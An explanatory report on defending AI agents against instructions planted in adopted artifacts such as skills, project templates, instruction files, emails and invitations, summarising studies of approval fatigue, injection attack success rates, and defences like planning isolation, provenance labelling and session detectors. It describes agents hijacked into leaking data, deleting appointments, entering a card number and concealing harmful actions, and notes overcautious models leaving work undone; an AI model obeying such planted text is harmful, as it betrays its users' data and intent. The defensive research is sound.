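For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One participant complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

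### Approving out of habit

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the way people stop paying attention after too many prompts. It reports that Claude Code's users approve 93% of prompts, and the company's later announcement gives 97%. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which suggests they give a plan more thought than a single command.

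Anthropic also tested people's attention directly. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check that uses a language model to review each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

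Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with that check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a special environment and had no projects of their own to lose. People might be more careful at home or at work, though probably not enough to close a gap of 75 percentage points. Adding the human decisions to the automated ones would have helped very little, because people caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed.

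Being careful in general, or knowing the risks, doesn't seem to stop developers from approving agents' actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers, too small a difference to rule out chance. Among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who did not. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness probably doesn't cause carelessness, but the result gives no reason to expect warnings about agents to work better than the hospital's phishing training, which changed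 very little.

People may also relax their standards over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between their earliest and latest reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. The agents' code may have improved over that time, which would justify some of the extra trust, but the study did not directly measure code quality.

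### Agreeing to trust a whole folder

When someone opens an unfamiliar project, the editor or coding agent uses a folder-trust prompt to ask whether they trust it. Saying yes can let the project's settings start programs without further approval. The code editor VS Code introduced such a prompt in 2021. VS Code's *Workspace Trust* (2021) explains that the software can't tell where code came from or whether it is malicious, but the user may know that a colleague wrote it. People who say no can still read the files in a restricted mode that prevents code from running automatically. In the current version of *Workspace Trust*, agents don't run at all in an untrusted folder.

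Asking the user whether to trust a project works best when the user knows the author and the author is honest. But even then it can fail, as when the Miasma worm spread through projects that people had good reason to trust. With a stranger's project, the user has to answer before knowing what is in it. VS Code's security guide recommends reviewing the project in restricted mode first, but Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) points out that the reviewer has to find every place where the project could start a program, because an attacker needs only one. It advises treating the decision to trust a project like running its setup script. Fake recruiters have already persuaded developers to trust malicious projects as part of a job application.

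Some trust prompts don't make the consequences clear. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* describes research by the security company Adversa AI on Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. All four prompts had "yes" as the default answer. Claude Code asked whether the folder was "a project you created or one you trust". An earlier version warned that the project could run code, and it let users trust the folder without starting its helper programs. Gemini CLI listed those programs by name, so a careful reader could check them.

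Anthropic rejected Adversa's report because it considers accepting the prompt to be consent to everything in the project. Adversa does not contest where Anthropic draws that line, but argues that the prompt doesn't tell developers enough about what they are agreeing to. Anthropic's position is consistent as a rule about responsibility, but much less convincing as a description of what people understand when they press Enter. OpenAI has since added a second review to Codex for commands that a project wants to run automatically. The review shows each command's exact definition, but can't show whether the files that the command uses are safe.

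### Why prompts are still worth keeping

People who have to approve each action can still stop many they didn't request. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group had to approve each action, another relied on an automated review, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

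The group with rules saw about 11 prompts per person, compared with 18 for those asked to approve each action, but blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. Yan's comparisons imply that asking people to approve each action blocked about 60% and the automated review about 54%. The rules did worse mainly because people chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved many of the excessive actions when asked. People approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in the group with rules.

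Differences between the studies may explain why people blocked around 60% here and only 13.6% in Anthropic's test. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, had just practised judging similar actions, and faced an excessive action more than a third of the time. In daily use such actions are rare, so people have less reason to stay alert. The excessive actions also originated with the agent, not with an attacker trying to make them look normal.

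The user also knows things that software may not, such as whether they meant to share a file. In Salerno's survey, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. An approval prompt is therefore useful when an agent tries to delete a folder while writing an email. It is less useful against a harmful setup step, because the user already expects the agent to install something.

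An automated check also has trouble with this kind of step. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that such a check is better than constantly asking the user for approval, but doubts that it could stop a malicious package whose documentation presents another harmful program as a normal part of testing. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that its check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In these misses, the check had usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

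## Which artifacts an agent should distrust by default

Users and automated checks both miss harmful steps that look like part of the task. An agent therefore needs a rule, set before it reads an artifact, for how to treat that artifact based on its type and source.

An agent that distrusts an artifact uses it only as information, so it doesn't follow instructions in the artifact or let it trigger consequential actions. These actions include sending data, spending money, running or installing software, changing permissions, and deleting something the user would struggle to restore. Distrust by default lasts until the user, or the organisation running the agent, lifts it for a particular artifact and purpose.

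Suppose an invitation contains a new meeting time and a request to forward the sales figures to an outside address. The agent can report the new time and mention the request, but it doesn't send the figures. It also treats as unproven any claim in the invitation that the finance director has approved sending them, because false information can mislead an agent just as a planted command can.

The rule is harder to apply when the user asks the agent to pay an invoice. The user has authorised a payment, but the account number comes from the invoice. The agent should show the number to the user or compare it with earlier payments before paying.

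Refusing to read an artifact is a stronger measure than distrusting it. It suits a wallpaper, which the agent doesn't need, but not an email that the user wants summarised. It is also safer against an altered image, because the image influences the model as soon as the model processes it, regardless of any rule the model has about instructions.

### Five questions for ranking artifacts

Distrust matters more for some artifacts than for others. Five questions help to rank them:

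1. Who could have written or changed it? This includes people who can alter it after the user adopts it, such as the new owner of a plugin.
2. Does the agent read it without being asked? If so, the user may not know that it played any part in a task.
3. Does it persist? A payload that stays in place can wait for a suitable task.
4. Do people and machines see the same content? If not, the user learns little by inspecting it.
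5. Does it carry authority or code? An attacker doesn't have to trick the model if the agent already treats the artifact as guidance, or if the computer runs it.

The ranking below is an original synthesis of the evidence and is neither official nor tested. It starts with the artifacts an agent should distrust most.

| Artifact | Who could have written or changed it | Read without being asked | Persists | Same content for people and machines | Authority or code |
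|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill or plugin | Its author, anyone who takes over the author's account, and owners of pages it links to | The description, then the rest when a task needs it | Until removed, and its effects on memory may last longer | Usually, though few users read it | Both |
| Project template | Its author and contributors | Some settings files, and the README during setup | In every copy | Not if it contains hidden comments | Often both |
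| Instruction file | Anyone who can change the project or write to the folder | Yes | Yes | Usually | Authority |
| Shared document or email | Anyone who knows the user's address | Often, through search | Until deleted | Not if it contains hidden text | Rarely |
| Invitation | Anyone the calendar settings allow | When the user asks about events | Until deleted | Usually, if the user opens it | No |
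| Font | Its designer, or whoever supplies it with a page | It changes the displayed text that the agent may read | With the page, or until uninstalled | Not if someone has altered it | Rarely |
| Wallpaper | Whoever made or altered the picture | Yes, if the screenshot shows it | Until replaced | Not if someone has altered it | No |

The ranking doesn't come from adding up the answers. A wallpaper does badly on the first four questions but ranks last, because it carries no authority or code and an agent can work without seeing it. A skill ranks first because the agent follows it as guidance and often has access to everything the user can reach. Project templates rank above instruction files because a template can contain an instruction file as well as settings that run code.

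| Artifact | Suggested default | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Skill or plugin | Load nothing until the user approves a particular version, and ask again if it changes | Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills, and ESET counted more than 3,000 |
| Project template | Read it as information, but run no setup script or settings file until the user has approved it | The Miasma worm spread through settings files, and Kao and colleagues' README attack succeeded in up to 85% of trials on a 2025 model |
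| Instruction file | Treat it as information until the user approves it, then accept guidance on method but no new downloads, recipients or permissions | Forever Security reported one attempted attack of unknown origin and success in over 90% of its own tests on Codex |
| Shared document or email | Summarise and quote it, but don't let it decide which files to fetch or where to send them | Researchers extracted data from several assistants, and Barracuda found real phishing emails aimed at assistants |
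| Invitation | Use the time, place and title as information only | Nassi and colleagues made Gemini delete appointments and switch on a boiler, using their own accounts |
| Font | Compare the stored and displayed text, and don't call a page safe if they differ | Eleven assistants wrongly cleared LayerX's page, but no published study appears to involve an installed font |
| Wallpaper | Hide it while the agent works | Aichberger and colleagues' attack worked on open models in a simulated computer |

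The evidence is strongest for the top two rows, where real attacks have reached users. The evidence for the lower rows comes mostly from demonstrations, and new findings could change their order. Wallpapers would rank higher if popular agents used openly available models and showed those models the user's desktop.

### Why success rates can't settle the order

Published attack success rates can't be used to rank artifacts fairly, because they come from tests with different models, tasks and definitions of success. A fair comparison would put the same instruction in several kinds of artifact and give each version to the same agent.

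*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 computing tasks, such as fixing bugs and setting up software, with 56 harmful instructions planted in file names, file contents, settings files, archives and command output. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, from 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The Claude figure is misleading because a spending limit cut many of Claude's runs short.

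*INFUSE* can't show whether a README is more dangerous than a settings file, or confirm any other part of the ranking. The software recorded which of 12 kinds of material the agent was reading, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report a success rate for each kind. Each attack also ran only on tasks with a suitable place for it, so the place, the task and the attack varied together. All the agents worked through a command line, and none of the tests covered wallpapers, altered fonts or skills.

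It does show that attack success varies widely with the user's task. Attacks succeeded in 51.6% of runs when the agent was writing technical documentation and 49.9% when it was organising files, but only 4.6% when it was processing images. In the tasks with the highest rates, the agent had to explore the surrounding files before acting. The researchers chose these tasks for closer study after seeing the results, so the findings don't establish whether exploring caused the high rates. If it did, an agent should distrust the same file more in some tasks than in others.

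The product around the model also affected whether attacks succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex, keeping the model and task the same, and only 22.4% succeeded again.

One defence close to distrust by default put the user's request in brackets, told the model to follow only that text and ignore instructions in files or command output, and repeated the reminder after every step. On tasks chosen because attacks often worked, the average attack success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. Another defence, which labelled each piece of material with its origin and added a short reminder not to obey it, cut the rate by 32.5 percentage points. These figures are approximate because some models didn't do the same tasks with and without a defence.

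These results are better than those Cao and colleagues got from a general warning about attacks, perhaps because the reminder came after every step, but roughly one attack in seven still succeeded. Under the rule, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed many more of its ordinary tasks, while Gemma 3 12B completed fewer.

### One laptop with several artifacts

Suppose a restaurant emails its new opening hours to a freelance designer, who asks an agent to put them on the restaurant's website. The designer built the site from a free template that came with an AGENTS.md file, and has installed a skill for making web pages. The designer's laptop also has a downloaded wallpaper and a calendar full of invitations.

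The agent doesn't need the wallpaper or the calendar, so its software hides the wallpaper and leaves the calendar closed. The agent reads the email to find the hours. The designer's request covers copying the hours and publishing the page. If the email also contains a request for the website's password, the agent tells the designer and sends nothing.

The AGENTS.md file includes a command for previewing the site. The command runs a script, so the agent uses it only if the designer has approved both the file and the script and neither has changed since. If the file also recommends installing a new package, the agent asks first, because the designer wanted only new opening hours. The designer's approval of the skill covers the installed version but not a later version or a web page that the skill links to.

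The site uses a font that came with the template. Before publishing, the agent checks that the displayed hours match the stored text, which search engines and screen readers will use.

The agent might ask the designer one question, about the package. If it refused to read anything made by an outsider, it couldn't do the job, because the hours are in an outsider's email. Under the rule David C relays, an agent that had all this material in its context at once would keep only the privileges of the restaurant or the template author, so it couldn't publish anything. Treating each artifact separately avoids this, though keeping the permissions apart in real software is harder.

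### When an artifact exists to give instructions

Default distrust, applied strictly, would make instruction files and skills pointless. A coding agent that ignored AGENTS.md would use the wrong commands and edit folders it should leave alone. Nguyen and colleagues told their models to ignore anything in files that looked like an instruction, which would rule out a legitimate AGENTS.md as well as a harmful one. Stripping hidden comments causes the same problem for projects that use those comments to coordinate their own agents.

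The user can lift this default distrust by approving a file. The file's authority then comes from the user's approval, not from its name or contents. The approval can also be limited. An instruction file may reasonably influence how an agent does a task, such as which coding style it uses, without deciding what the task is or who receives the results.

The boundary isn't always clear, because some guidance on method is consequential. A project's test command runs whatever code the project contains, and a skill for a new product may have to install that product. In *INFUSE*, GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as prerequisites for its task. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of runs with an attack, so a user who checked only the finished work would usually have found nothing missing.

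The objection therefore works against blanket distrust, but not against distrust as a starting point. The agent's maker still has to decide what should count as a good reason to lift the default.

### How a deceived user defeats each reason for trust

An agent could trust an artifact because of its location, author or signature, or because the user consented to it. Each of these tests keeps out some attackers, but a user who has adopted a harmful artifact has often already made it pass.

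An artifact's location is the easiest thing to check. Software can follow instruction files inside a project and ignore those in email attachments. But people often move artifacts from untrusted places to trusted ones, as when a user copies a file from a stranger's website into their own project or an employee saves an outsider's document to a company's shared drive. An instruction file in the Downloads folder also gains authority when a coding agent starts there.

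An agent that trusts artifacts based on their author would reject an invitation from a stranger, but not an altered Word report that a colleague unknowingly passes on. Attackers also take over accounts or imitate known names, as the publisher of the fake Paperclip skills did. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies, calls the use of similar names for malicious tools "squatting".

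A digital signature makes imitation harder, but it doesn't prove that the user chose the right signer. In the EvilAI campaign, the attacker had signed some of the programs, so their signatures confirmed only that users were installing the attacker's software unaltered.

An agent can know that its user wants it to follow somebody else's instructions only if the user explicitly consents. But people consent to what they believe an artifact is. Someone who accepts a recipe manager that steals passwords hasn't knowingly agreed to the theft, even though their click is the same as if they had.

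Consent also depends on the agent asking for it. Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, tested several such agents for Microsoft, mainly OpenAI's Operator. They don't name the others. They found that planted content could lead an agent to skip a confirmation or treat a risky action as harmless. Websites often couldn't tell whether the user or the agent had clicked, because both used the same logged-in session. The agents also couldn't track where their input came from, so they had little basis for deciding when to ask.

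The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval. They also warn against checking permissions only when the system starts, because an attacker can later exploit an outdated approval.

A signature combined with consent is stronger than either alone, since the user then approves a particular version from a particular publisher. The approval should still cover only the purpose for which the user adopted the artifact. Liking a picture enough to use it as wallpaper is no reason to let it influence what an agent does with the user's email. A skill for designing web pages should have access to the website's files but not to the user's passwords. A narrow approval also limits what an attacker can do if the user was deceived.

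### What official guidance recommends

The six agencies' guide is the most detailed official advice. It recommends that agents consider how trustworthy a data source is when making decisions, and that developers set a clear priority order for instructions. Developers and vendors should check that outside components come from trusted sources, keep a register of them, and limit agents to approved tools and versions. Tool descriptions should follow a standard format without persuasive language, because such language makes models more likely to choose a tool.

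The agencies go further than most vendors by advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. Few workplace assistants would meet that condition, since much of their work is reading company mail. The guide supports different levels of trust, but it doesn't specify which level a font, an invitation or an instruction file should have.

NIST, the US standards agency, is at an earlier stage. In January, it requested advice on securing agents and named indirect prompt injection as one of the risks (Federal Register, 2026). Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, count more than 80 substantive replies. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, with a focus on agents, and is accepting comments until December 18. The draft should give vendors and regulators a shared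 vocabulary, and NIST intends it to inform later standards.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, released one for AI agents in December 2025, according to Lumenova AI (2026). The six agencies recommend OWASP's work for planning defences, but warn that its 2025 list for language models and a similar catalogue, MITRE ATLAS, may not cover attacks specific to agents.

An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes agents that deal with the public as more exposed to untrusted input than agents inside an organisation. This is a sensible starting point, but it can understate the risk from carriers, because an internal agent also reads outsiders' text when an employee installs a skill or saves a downloaded template.

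The guidance differs on how much to rely on the model. The six agencies recommend several layers of defence, including a clear order of instructions and filters for prompt injection. David C puts more weight on fixed rules that limit what the system can do, and warns against blocking known bad phrases because attackers can reword them endlessly. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the cloud company AWS and the security training organisation SANS similarly regard instructions in a prompt as suggestions and recommend "default-deny", which blocks whatever nobody has explicitly allowed. Some attacks still succeeded despite Nguyen and colleagues' repeated reminders, which supports that view.

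### Who is responsible

Vendors seem readier to accept responsibility when the user has done little to enable the attack. Microsoft treated EchoLeak as a flaw in its own product, and Google did the same with GeminiJack. But Anthropic regards accepting a folder-trust prompt as consent to everything in the project, and several companies said that LayerX's misleading page was outside the scope of their bug-reporting programmes. Even so, Microsoft fixed SearchLeak, which required the victim to click a link, and Anthropic and OpenAI fixed the flaw that let a plugin change after approval.

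Official advice spreads the responsibility more widely. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners assign most of the checking of outside components to developers and vendors, and the monitoring of agents to vendors and the organisations that run them. They also tell organisations to decide in advance who is accountable for an agent's mistakes. The think tank FDD (2026) argued in its comment to NIST that accountability should be designed into a system from the beginning rather than added later to satisfy the rules.

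David C expects some risk to remain after all this work, and leaves an organisation's risk owners to decide whether to accept it. If they can't tolerate it, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool. That is reasonable advice for a bank or a hospital, but someone who installs a skill at home is the operator, risk owner and user at once, and has no security team.

The vendor is usually the only party that can set a safe default before a home user adopts anything, as Microsoft eventually did with AutoRun and macros. An organisation can reasonably be held responsible for the exceptions it makes to that default. Users can be held responsible for an approval only if the prompt made clear what they were allowing. So a vendor can fairly blame someone who trusted a folder after seeing a list of the programs it would start, but has a much weaker case if they were asked only whether they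 trusted the folder.

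## How distrust can be enforced, and what it costs

A rule such as "never follow instructions in an email" helps only if something makes the agent obey it. Developers can train the model to ignore planted instructions, or design the system so that planted text can't change what the agent does. They can also limit the agent's permissions and search its records for signs of an attack. All of these measures let some attacks through, and most make the agent slower, less capable or more expensive to run.

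### Training the model to ignore planted instructions

A company can show a model many planted instructions during training and reward it for continuing the user's task. The training applies to everything the model later reads, whether in an email, a README or a screenshot, and the user doesn't have to do anything.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a public competition to defeat this training. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. Each contestant could write one part of what the agent read, such as an email, a code comment or a web advert. In most scenarios, an attempt counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user an answer that concealed it.

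Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But the rates are too low in one respect, because they exclude harmful actions that the agent's answer failed to conceal. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and nearly half of these were excluded for this reason. If an agent sends a file to a stranger, the user loses control of the file even if the answer reveals what happened.

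A success rate per attempt includes every clumsy first draft, so it is a poor measure of what a persistent attacker can do. Contestants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successful attacks continued at a steady rate throughout the competition, with no sign that contestants were running out of them.

Someone who prepares an artifact for strangers to adopt usually doesn't know which model will read it, but attacks that work on a strong model often work on others too. Dziemian and colleagues retested attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, and these worked on the other models in 44% to 81% of trials. Attacks that had succeeded only against weak models rarely worked on strong ones.

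Newer models have replaced all 13. Companies publish the newer models' test results in documents called system cards. The results depend heavily on the setting and on how often the attacker can try. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards.

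Attackers can try repeatedly more easily with some adopted artifacts than with others. They can't revise a wallpaper that people have already downloaded, but they can keep changing a web page that an installed skill links to.

Claude Opus 5, a later model, did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

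Even so, it is too strong to call the problem solved. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what attackers try, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers, however, look for the cases that testers missed. The browser result also applies only to Anthropic's own software, and other companies' models may be much weaker, as GPT-5.6 Sol was in the Trajectory Labs test.

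Safeguards outside the model can account for much of the improvement. In Anthropic's earlier browser tests, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% of the time with Anthropic's improved safeguards added.

### Why a trained model still misjudges who is speaking

Ye and colleagues found that models go by a passage's style more than its label, a tendency that training has to overcome. When the researchers labelled ordinary user messages as tool output, four freely available models still internally represented 76% to 88% of the text as the user's, and no more than 20% as tool output.

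Many models write out their reasoning before they answer and then act on its conclusions, and they can treat a stranger's text as part of that reasoning. When Ye and colleagues planted text imitating such reasoning in a web page, the attack's success rate rose from 2% or less for most models to between 56% and 70%.

A related test with harmful chat requests suggests that the models weren't evaluating the argument in the text. An absurd justification succeeded 60% of the time, and a plausible one 63%. Removing the style of a model's reasoning while keeping the argument lowered the success rate from 61% to 10%.

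Ye and colleagues warn that training a model to recognise such tricks can also make it suspicious of legitimate requests. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous-looking uploads may refuse one its user wants, and so make a decision that should be the user's. Caution can also leave work undone, as when Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer in about half of Nakibly and Babo's tests.

Ye and colleagues could examine internal activity only in models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. Larger commercial models may distinguish sources better, and the results for Opus 5 are consistent with that.

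### Fixing the plan before the agent sees the screen

Another approach is to keep planted text away from the part of the system that decides what to do, because the text will sometimes fool a model. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to computer-use agents. The title refers to CaMeL, an earlier design for agents that use text-based tools.

Suppose a user asks for last month's invoice from a supplier's website. The system works as follows:

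1. A planning model receives the user's request but never sees the screen. It writes the whole plan in advance as a short program, including what to do if the site shows a cookie notice or is slow to load.
2. A second model looks at the screen and answers the questions in the plan, such as where the download button is.
3. A separate check compares the second model's description with a condition in the plan, such as "the invoice page is open", and returns only true or false.
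4. Ordinary software uses that result to choose a branch of the plan, and carries out the action written there.

If the supplier's page contains an instruction to email the invoice to someone else, the agent doesn't send it, because the plan has no step for sending email. Making the instruction more persuasive doesn't change this, since the planning model never reads it.

The planner has to prepare for screens it can't see. Its plans averaged 213 lines of code with about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for the text-based tasks the original CaMeL handled. Roughly half the steps in a typical plan were fallbacks that never ran.

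Foerster and colleagues report that the design retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance. This figure comes from 109 tasks that an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the protection. With it, the agent completed 62 (57%) when given five attempts at each task, but only 31 (28%) when given one. In daily use, someone would have to work out which of the five attempts had succeeded, and a failed attempt might already have deleted a file or sent a message.

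The paper also reports an improvement of up to 19% for small open models. But that figure compares the best of three protected attempts with a single unprotected one. On first attempts, the small model UITars completed 51 of 339 tasks with the protection and 60 without it.

Even the 28% may make the design look better than it is, because the researchers stopped the unprotected agents after 15 steps to save time and money. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 37.7% on the full set of tasks under this limit, but its published score with 50 steps is 58.1%. The protected agent also used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected one, a modest drawback by comparison.

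The plan still depends on the second model's description of the page. If that model mistakes an advert for a cookie notice, the agent might click on it, because the plan includes a step for closing cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried comparing the second model's answers with the page's code and with another model's answers. Both checks failed against some attacks, including one that used an altered picture, and broader checks flagged more harmless pages.

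An attacker who steers the plan can trigger only actions that the plan already contains, but a click on the wrong link can take the agent to a malicious website.

The design also suits only tasks whose steps the planner can guess from the request. It works poorly for installing an unfamiliar software project, because the steps are in the README, which the planner isn't allowed to read.

### Labelling each part of a page by its origin

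*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes INTACT, a design for agents that use web pages. INTACT lets the model read the page, but only in pieces, and records who supplied each piece.

A typical web page contains adverts, payment forms and other material from other companies. If an advertiser's script writes a button directly into the page, the browser treats that button as the site's own. INTACT avoids this by recording which script created or changed each element. On 1,270 real home pages, it attributed an average of 22.7% of the elements to third parties, compared with 10.0% using the browser's standard records.

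INTACT then finds the part of the page most relevant to the task and shows it to the model one element at a time, along with the user's request and a list of the actions chosen so far. For each element, the model decides whether the task needs it and what to do with it. An advert's text can therefore influence what the agent does with the advert, but not what it does with the site's checkout button.

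Separate software carries out the decisions. It rejects any action the element doesn't allow, such as clicking on an ordinary paragraph, and it asks the user before acting on anything from a third party.

Iqbal tested this on 1,091 of the pages by inserting one attack into each. Iqbal told the model to obey any instruction it found, so the test measured what happens after an attack has fooled it. An ordinary planner, which read the whole page at once, followed the attack on 73.1% of the pages. With INTACT, 12.8% of the attacks led to a proposed step, and none of those steps could have gone ahead without the user's consent.

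In the test, INTACT stopped nearly all attacks in which the planted text told the agent to act on another part of the page. But when the attacker's own element was the bait and sat directly in the page, over 40% of attacks led to a request for consent. In most of these cases, the planner proposed clicking a "Continue" button that looked like the next step of a form. The user then has to spot the problem, and people who see many prompts tend to approve them out of habit.

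Under INTACT, only 112 of the 1,091 ordinary tasks needed consent. In 58 of those, the third party was a service that handles cookie choices, and in 22 it was the site's own material at a different web address.

Iqbal estimates that the design reduces functionality on 3.7% of tasks. That estimate is uncertain, because a language model judged the plans but nobody carried them out, and it couldn't reach a verdict on about a third of them. Some tasks are clearly harder for a model working under this design. It can't pick the cheapest of several flights, for example, because it never sees two prices together.

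Planning also took a median of 83 seconds per task, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary planner. Iqbal calculates that running many of the steps in parallel could cut this to about 12.5 seconds, but hasn't built that version. Each task also cost about a quarter of a cent more.

The labels have a gap for shared documents and email, because INTACT treats whatever the site itself delivers as trusted. A webmail site delivers strangers' emails as part of its own pages, so the software would not ask for consent before acting on a link in one. Showing the model one element at a time would still help, because the email's text couldn't affect decisions about the rest of the inbox.

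### Limiting what the agent can reach

Limits on an agent's access protect the user even when the model is fooled and nobody is watching. For example, an agent can't reveal a card number it doesn't have. These limits are inconvenient, though, because the user has to grant access again whenever a task needs it.

*Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that such a limit would have prevented. An agent was filling in a job application that asked for a credit card number. It had instructions not to provide sensitive information, and at first it refused. But it didn't notice that it had already submitted the form, so it kept trying and eventually entered the number, even though its instructions hadn't changed.

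A web agent's harness is the software that gives the model a page, prompts it to choose an action and carries that action out. Wu and colleagues compared six harnesses, each with seven models, on 505 attack tasks. They counted a failed attack as a successful defence only if the agent could perform the same action when it was harmless, to exclude attacks that failed because the agent wasn't capable of the action.

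The harness Agent-E resisted 83.79% of attacks when running GPT-4o, while Skyvern 2.0 resisted 42.89% with the same model. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, resisted more attacks than GPT-4o on average, but fewer in Agent-E (75.19%). These figures include attacks other than planted content, because the user made the harmful request in nearly a third of the tasks.

Agent-E passes the model only the text and controls that seem relevant to the task. This filter explains only part of Agent-E's result. When the researchers switched it off for 100 tasks with harmful web pages, the share of attacks that Agent-E stopped while reading the page fell from 56.94% to 50.70%. Giving Agent-E's planner the user's original request to compare with each planned step had a larger effect. The planner then stopped 43.59% of the attacks that reached it, up from 19.35%.

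Agent-E was also less capable, as it could perform the required action in 61.33% of tasks, compared with 85.25% for Skyvern 2.0. The two agents differ in many ways, so this doesn't show that security caused the gap.

The harnesses that used fixed rules to turn a planned action into a click stopped none of the attacks that had reached that stage. This is unsurprising, since the rules were there to operate the browser. But a permission system that checked actions at this stage would also struggle, because a click on "Submit" looks the same whether the form contains a shoe size or a password. Permissions are easier to enforce on the password itself than on the click.

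### Why detectors look better in tests than in use

A company can also review the records of finished sessions for signs that an attacker has taken over an agent. This may reveal stolen passwords in time to change them, but it can't undo a payment. A detector usually gives each session a score and raises an alert if the score is high enough.

Real attacks are rare, but most tests of detectors include many of them. Suppose a detector flags 90% of attacked sessions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. These rates and all the numbers in this table are invented.

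| | Laboratory test | Daily use |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked sessions | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | 100 | 9,900 |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 90 |
| False alerts | 5 | 495 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 94.7% | 15.4% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. Only the number of harmless sessions has changed. In general, if *p* is the share of sessions that are attacked, *d* the share of attacks the detector flags and *f* the share of harmless sessions it flags, then the share of alerts that are correct is:

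*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In the daily-use column, *p* is 1%. For half of the alerts to be correct at that rate, the detector must wrongly flag no more than about one in 110 harmless sessions.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) shows that a detector can do well on a common measure and still raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. In the eleven published evaluations it reviews, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test material. Of the several detectors the paper tests, one scored an attacked session higher than a harmless one 87.9% of the time. But if 2% of sessions were attacks, that detector would raise 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, and only about 15 would be correct.

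The share of correct alerts also depended on whether the harmless sessions resembled attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, 11.7% of alerts would be correct if all the harmless sessions were plainly ordinary, and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks.

New tools made the detectors less reliable. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools an agent had used, the same detector's false alarm rate rose from 19% to 66%. Plugins often give an agent tools that a detector has never seen, so detection may get worse just when a user has installed something risky.

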